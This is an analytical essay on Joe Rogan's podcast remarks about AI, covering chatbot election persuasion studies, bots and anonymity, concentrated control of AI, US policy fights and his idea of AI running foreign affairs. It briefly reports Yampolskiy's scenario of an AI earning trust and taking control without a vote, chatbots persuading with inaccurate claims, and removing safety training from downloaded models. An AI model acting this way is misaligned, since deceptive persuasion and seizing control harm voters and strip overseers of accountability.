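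Rogan also complains about recommendation systems, which choose what each user sees. He told McConaughey that they were "programming you based on your worst instincts" and that his own feed was full of assassinations and car accidents. Real people can supply all of these videos, so this doesn't require bots. Rogan gets some from the comedian Tom Segura, and the two send each other the most horrible thing they have each found that day.

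Experimental evidence supports a mild version of this complaint. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the order of posts on X for about 1,250 Americans during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down. After ten days of seeing less of this material, people felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. People who saw more of it felt about two points colder. The effect was small, but users would struggle to notice the reordering that caused it.

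### Yampolskiy's objection

Yampolskiy agreed with Rogan that more and more online material is fake, but thought Rogan was worrying about the wrong thing. In Speak's transcript, Yampolskiy listed the immediate problems that concern people, including bias, unemployment and the chance that AI "will influence some election". His own main concern is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which he believes nobody could control and which "can take us out".

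If Yampolskiy is right about the probability of extinction, a stolen election is plainly the smaller harm, but it is still a serious one, and a country can work on both. The two dangers may also be connected. Rogan wondered whether a sentient AI would spread this sort of confusion to benefit itself. Yampolskiy said today's systems couldn't plan at that level, then described how a later one might make itself useful, teach people to trust it, and take control "without ever voting on it". That scenario also depends on persuasion. Rogan's scenario requires an AI with its own aims, while using AI to sway an election requires only a person with money.

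### Persuasion in experiments

Rogan told Kosta that "the power that AI is going to have over populations" will be "unprecedented" (Sportskeeda). He expected fake news stories that nobody could tell from real ones. Researchers have since tested a more direct kind of influence, in which a chatbot argues with a voter.

Hause Lin and colleagues published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. More than 2,300 Americans took part. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier American elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about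 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved around 10 points.

The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong. Those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Its experiments covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. In follow-ups a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

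This supports what Rogan says about power more than what he says about method. He talks about deception and psychological programming, but the most effective technique in these trials was filling a conversation with information. A listener who prides himself on following the evidence may be as easy to persuade as anyone else, particularly if he can't check it during the conversation.

The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but Rogan fears bots that hide what they are. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested something closer to this on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Over several months they posted AI-written comments under invented identities, without telling the users. They reported in an early write-up that these comments changed people's stated views three to six times as often as human comments did, but decided not to publish it after an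 outcry over the ethics. Because the forum's users had asked to be persuaded, the ratio would probably be lower in an ordinary political argument. But the experiment does show that people can debate a machine for a long time without realising it.

### Persuasion in real elections

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025), emphasises that a campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching voters, the researchers estimated that persuading one person would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary methods. Ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale, because few people will choose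 to have a political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. This obstacle could shrink as people take more of their questions to chatbots they already use, which is one reason the political slant of those products matters.

Opponents can use chatbots too, and the effects of two persuasive campaigns may largely cancel out. Most people who move four points on a scale stay on the same side of it. These studies also recorded what people said, not how they voted.

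Romania is the best-known case of a court acting on an alleged online campaign. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced one pro-Georgescu campaign to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. There were strong signs of coordination, but also serious doubts about who was behind it, and Romania had no measurement of how many votes the accounts had changed. Many Romanians were angry enough at the established parties to vote for an outsider anyway.

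There is little evidence that AI fakes swung other elections in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the deepfakes they studied from that year had no deceptive intent, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably affected the American result, but said there was too little data on how such material affects voters. Both reviews are good evidence against the claim that AI had already decided elections, but the tools have become much more powerful since then, so the reviews are a poor guide to what AI can do next.

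Rogan's test of an election is unreliable because who wins doesn't show whether the vote was rigged or voters were manipulated. Newswav reports that after Trump won in 2024, Rogan said that "voting is still real" and that Trump was "clearly" too big to rig. There was no evidence of mass fraud in 2020, so voting had been real then too. Rigging is also different from the manipulation Rogan described to McConaughey. Bots can mislead voters even when officials count every vote correctly, and they can be everywhere without changing the winner.

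### Bots and anonymity

Rogan dislikes the most direct way to stop bots, which would be to make people prove who they are before they post. In March 2026, he criticised suggestions to tie online posts to real identities, according to Shortform's *#2466*. He was talking with the British podcasters Francis Foster and Konstantin Kisin, and the same conversation covered fake AI-made content that looks professional.

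Addressing one of Rogan's two worries can worsen the other. A register of who wrote every post would make bots harder to run, but it would also save the government in Ball's scenario most of its work. Anonymity protects both dissidents and bot operators. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Personhood credentials* (2024), in which a person proves once to an institution that he is human and then uses a cryptographic token that doesn't reveal his name. Websites could limit each person to a few accounts without learning who anyone was. This remedy probably fits Rogan's concerns best, but a government or a company would have to issue the tokens, and people could still rent theirs to bot operators.

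## AI in the hands of a few companies or governments

Rogan's fears about surveillance and manipulation both raise the question of who will control the most capable AI. He has called such a system a "digital god". Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan on AI* quotes him using the phrase with Bob Lazar, who says he once studied alien spacecraft for the US government. A remark attributed to Rogan in mid-2026 describes a "select few" controlling the digital god. It is quoted without a guest's name or an episode number, so its exact wording is less certain.

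Rogan usually makes this case in scattered remarks, which together form an argument with four premises: advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive influence over everyone else, only a few people will control it, those people haven't earned the public's trust, and nothing now in place would reliably stop them from abusing it.

Rogan mostly takes it for granted that AI would give a few companies or governments decisive influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has developed the argument further. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him in September 2025, writes that a handful of superintelligent systems would in effect control everything, including armies of robots and the information people see. That scenario depends on AI becoming far more capable than people. If several companies stay within a few months of each other in AI development, none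 of them may be able to overrule the rest, though together they would still be a select few.

### Altman and the stock options

Rogan's distrust of the people in charge comes partly from meeting one of them. He interviewed OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2023, and in July 2025 he told Yampolskiy that it had been like talking to "a politician who is in the middle of a presidential [election] cycle", according to TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Says OpenAI’s Sam Altman Comes Across Like He’s Running for*. Rogan said Altman's answers sounded as if a focus group had vetted them, and that Altman was going to leave the studio and carry on building a "monster" that would destroy the human race. He also called Altman a "very nice guy" and said he had nothing against him.

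Careful answers are weak evidence of dishonesty. Lawyers and senators may later quote anything the head of OpenAI says, so he has reason to be careful even when telling the truth. Rogan's format favours guests who talk freely, but a relaxed guest can also mislead people.

OpenAI's own board gave a better reason for doubt in November 2023, weeks after the interview, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees who wanted him back were about to sell shares in the company at a high price. A law firm later reviewed the episode and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, it had the formal power to fire him but couldn't keep him out.

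That last detail fits Rogan's theory that money influences what people say about AI. He began the conversation with Yampolskiy by saying that accounts of AI's dangers differ greatly depending on how much the speaker has invested in it. People with AI companies tell him it will be good for humanity, while people like Yampolskiy warn him about the dangers.

Yampolskiy replied that this was "actually not true", because the field's leaders are on record about the danger. In Speak's automated transcript, he puts their estimates of the chance of human extinction at 30%, while Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes him as saying "20 to 30 percent". He exaggerated by saying "all of them", but his point is sound. In 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics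 and nuclear war.

A financial stake doesn't reliably make people sound optimistic, but Yampolskiy thinks it affects what they do. He said most people would call it a bad idea to build something they can't control, but "some training and some stock options" can persuade them that they might be able to control it. "That's the issue. Right? Stock options," Rogan said. Yampolskiy admitted that he would probably take the job if a company offered him $100 million.

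Earlier in the conversation, Rogan said of people who claim they can control such a system, "I don't believe that they believe it." He can't know that, but some insiders have since said similar things. West reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

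Altman himself fits the theory poorly. Rogan told Yampolskiy there was "deception" about how much Altman makes from OpenAI. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund, and he has also invested in firms that do business with OpenAI. Those are reasonable grounds for wanting fuller disclosure. But if he owned almost none of the company, stock options can't be the main reason he kept building AI. Ambition, or a belief that somebody worse would build it first, would explain it at least as well.

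### A billion users

Andreessen disputes that only a few people will control AI. He told Rogan in May 2026 that it is spreading, not centralising, since about a billion people use it. In its introduction to the conversation, his firm reasons that AI offers individuals "capabilities that previously required teams of experts". According to Shortform's *#2501* (2026), he also said that models now surpass human experts in fields such as medicine and law.

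This does transfer power, but mostly from doctors and lawyers. A tenant who can't afford a solicitor can now get a decent explanation of her lease from a chatbot, but she has no say in how the chatbot works. The company that runs it can change its instructions overnight, raise the price, keep a record of what she asks, or close her account. Concentration of control means that few people decide what powerful AI does, so even a billion users are no evidence against it. They may even add to it, because a company has more influence when more people rely on its product.

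Andreessen's other views make his reassurance less convincing. If AI is going to be the "control layer" for schools and government, as he told Weiss, it matters a great deal who can alter it. Chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips companies use to train large models, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. A government that can block the sale of those chips has some control over every company that needs them.

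Open-weight models are a better answer to Rogan's concern about concentrated control than the number of users. Once someone downloads one, its maker can't withdraw that copy, rewrite its instructions or read the conversations. A hospital or a small country could run its own copy and keep using it after a dispute with the company.

However, the maker still decides what to release next. Only a few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. A hospital can tolerate that delay, but it could be decisive if Rogan is right about the digital god, because a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might gain a great deal in a few months. Even after a model is released, someone with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of it than someone with ten.

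Rogan has also shared the opposite concern, that anyone, anywhere, can now make a dangerous AI. The comedian Duncan Trussell raised it in the episode that Shortform's *#2481* summarises, where he described downloading models to his own hardware and removing their safety training.

Both fears are reasonable, but the obvious remedy for each makes the other worse. Releasing every model would weaken the select few but give Trussell's anonymous tinkerer access to more models. Keeping the strongest models on company servers would do the reverse. One compromise is to release models unless tests show they could help someone cause mass casualties, for example by designing a pathogen. Even this would require an institution that people trust to run the tests and that has the authority to stop a release.

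### Yampolskiy on who builds it

Yampolskiy's disagreement is more fundamental than Andreessen's. Rogan said competition with China and Russia almost guarantees that everyone will develop advanced AI, because each country thinks an enemy's version would be worse and feels it must build its own. Yampolskiy agreed that countries are in a race, but said that if nobody can control superintelligence, "it doesn't really matter who builds it".

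If Yampolskiy is right, the select few won't control the digital god either, and the second premise is false. But his conclusion requires near certainty, and he does put the chance of disaster at about 99.9%. Someone who put it at 30% would think the builders will probably keep control, and would have good reason to care who they are. Yampolskiy also accepts that in the short term whoever has the better AI will win wars, so even on his view, Rogan's worry about control applies in full to the years before superintelligence.

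A few executives are deciding whether to build the technology at all. Yampolskiy told Rogan that the labs are running an experiment on eight billion people who haven't consented, and couldn't, because nobody understands what they would be agreeing to. This is also a complaint about concentrated power, but it concerns the decision to take the risk, while Rogan's usually concerns what the winners would do afterwards.

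Kokotajlo tries to deal with both problems. In the future he hopes for, governments agree on limits and verify them by monitoring the hardware, and a democratic process decides what values the most powerful systems should have. He puts the chance of this happening at only about 25% to 30%.

Yampolskiy didn't think companies would stop by themselves. If a chief executive decided that the research was too dangerous, he said, investors would pull their money or replace him. Events in September 2026 partly tested this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had agreed on shared safety standards. West reports that OpenAI then slowed its work and that Anthropic, xAI and Google followed. OpenAI's pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), and its investors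 did not replace anybody. This shows that a company can stop for at least eleven days, but OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again, so it does little to answer Rogan's fourth premise.

### Washington and the states

If companies can't be relied on to check themselves, the usual alternative is government, but Rogan distrusts government too. His reactions to two episodes in American AI policy seem at first to contradict each other.

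Andreessen came on the show in November 2024, three weeks after Trump's election. He said Biden administration officials had told him their plans for AI in meetings that spring. By his account, they expected two or three large companies to dominate the field under close government control, and told him not to fund start-ups because the government wouldn't allow them to succeed. Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that, and Andreessen said you go and endorse Donald Trump. Rogan didn't press him on who had said these things or whether they were official policy.

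The administration's published policy was much milder. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. It didn't require a licence, and it told agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open-weight models for now. A government that planned to hand AI to two or three companies would have been unlikely to defend the free release of their competitors' models.

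Andreessen may be reporting a real conversation, since officials sometimes say things in private that never become policy, but nobody has published a record of it. He also invests in the start-ups that such a plan would have destroyed, and Rogan later remarked to Yampolskiy that what people tell him about AI depends on their financial stake in it. Andreessen's general fear still has some basis. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, and expensive licences tend to protect companies that can already afford them.

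The second episode, #2331, came in June 2025, while Congress was considering the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's large tax and spending bill. The House version included the state-law moratorium, which would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. *Joe Rogan on AI Safety* (Michael_2358, 2025), a forum post written later that month, describes Rogan as "astonished and appalled" when he discussed it. The writer was surprised that Rogan didn't connect the provision with investors such as Andreessen, since Rogan had seemed to agree with Andreessen about Biden.

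The writer guessed that Trump's supporters in venture capital had got the provision inserted. The text came from a House committee, and there is no public proof that Andreessen helped draft it, but his firm supported it, as did lobbyists for several of the largest technology companies.

Under the moratorium, Congress could still have passed laws on AI, and general laws against fraud or discrimination would still have applied. Supporters argued that start-ups can't follow fifty different sets of rules, and that a model used everywhere needs one national standard. Those are reasonable arguments for a national standard, but the bill didn't contain one. It would have removed the states' rules and left Congress to decide later whether to replace them.

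Like Rogan, many Republicans disliked the moratorium, including seventeen governors who opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, which Trump then signed.

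After another attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

Rogan's two reactions are compatible. Someone can object both to officials choosing two or three winners and to Congress stopping states from regulating AI, because either step would leave fewer people able to restrain whoever controls AI. A law that California passed in September 2025, which the ten-year moratorium would have blocked, shows that the middle position is workable. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't stop anyone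 from founding a start-up, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Rogan seems to have reached the two positions by treating Andreessen's story as one about government overreach and the moratorium as one about corporate overreach, without asking what sort of oversight he would accept. Andreessen's story was also an argument for electing the people who later supported the moratorium. Rogan can't be blamed for not foreseeing that in November 2024, but he could have seen the connection by June 2025.

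### The "crazy hope"

In September 2026 Rogan told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people might eventually "farm off" the work of government, including relations with other countries, to AI instead of untrustworthy officials. *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he imagined all international conflicts ending at once when AI took charge of weapons. Rogan knew the idea would terrify people, but asked them to think of the "disastrous effects" of leaving humans in charge. He also said that AI taking over the world would be horrifying, and about two weeks later he told Morril, "I think we're in trouble."

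Rogan called this a hope, not a forecast, so he may have expected something worse. Still, it is hard to square with what he told Yampolskiy in 2025. He thought a superintelligence would see people much as people see chimpanzees, as creatures that are great but shouldn't have guns or make "global geopolitical decisions". He was describing a loss of power then, but with Rovelli he described much the same arrangement as a possible route to peace.

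Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants people to keep more control over AI, rejected the idea. "AI is a tool, not a governing authority," she told Fox News Digital. She said AI has no soul, conscience or moral judgment and is not accountable to the American people. She also said humans must continue to make decisions about war.

Her point about accountability is the strongest of these, because it holds whether or not a machine could have a conscience. Voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war, and a court can try a general who orders a massacre, but neither threat would deter a model. Rogan could fairly reply that leaders are seldom punished for their wars either, and that elections haven't prevented many of them. But that is a reason to make leaders more accountable, and handing their work to something nobody can vote out would remove what accountability there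 is.

A more limited version wouldn't end war, but it avoids much of her objection because no one has to give up the power to say no. AI could model how a rival might react to a threat, or check whether both sides are keeping to a ceasefire, while an elected person makes the decision and answers for it. Scribner notes that the US government already uses AI in military operations and policymaking and keeps humans accountable in the chain of command.

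Rogan's full version requires somebody to build an AI that can overrule armies. If an American company trained it, China would have little reason to accept its judgment, and the United States would have just as little reason to accept a Chinese one's. If several countries trained it together, they would first have to agree on what counts as aggression and who owns disputed territory, which are among the things they fight about. Its makers would also have to choose the values it applied, as they do with any chatbot.

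Ownership would be just as contentious. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the company could forbid the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was over contract terms for one model that advises people. If an AI governed the use of weapons, whoever won such a dispute would have the decisive influence that Rogan fears. He has not said which company or government he would trust with it.
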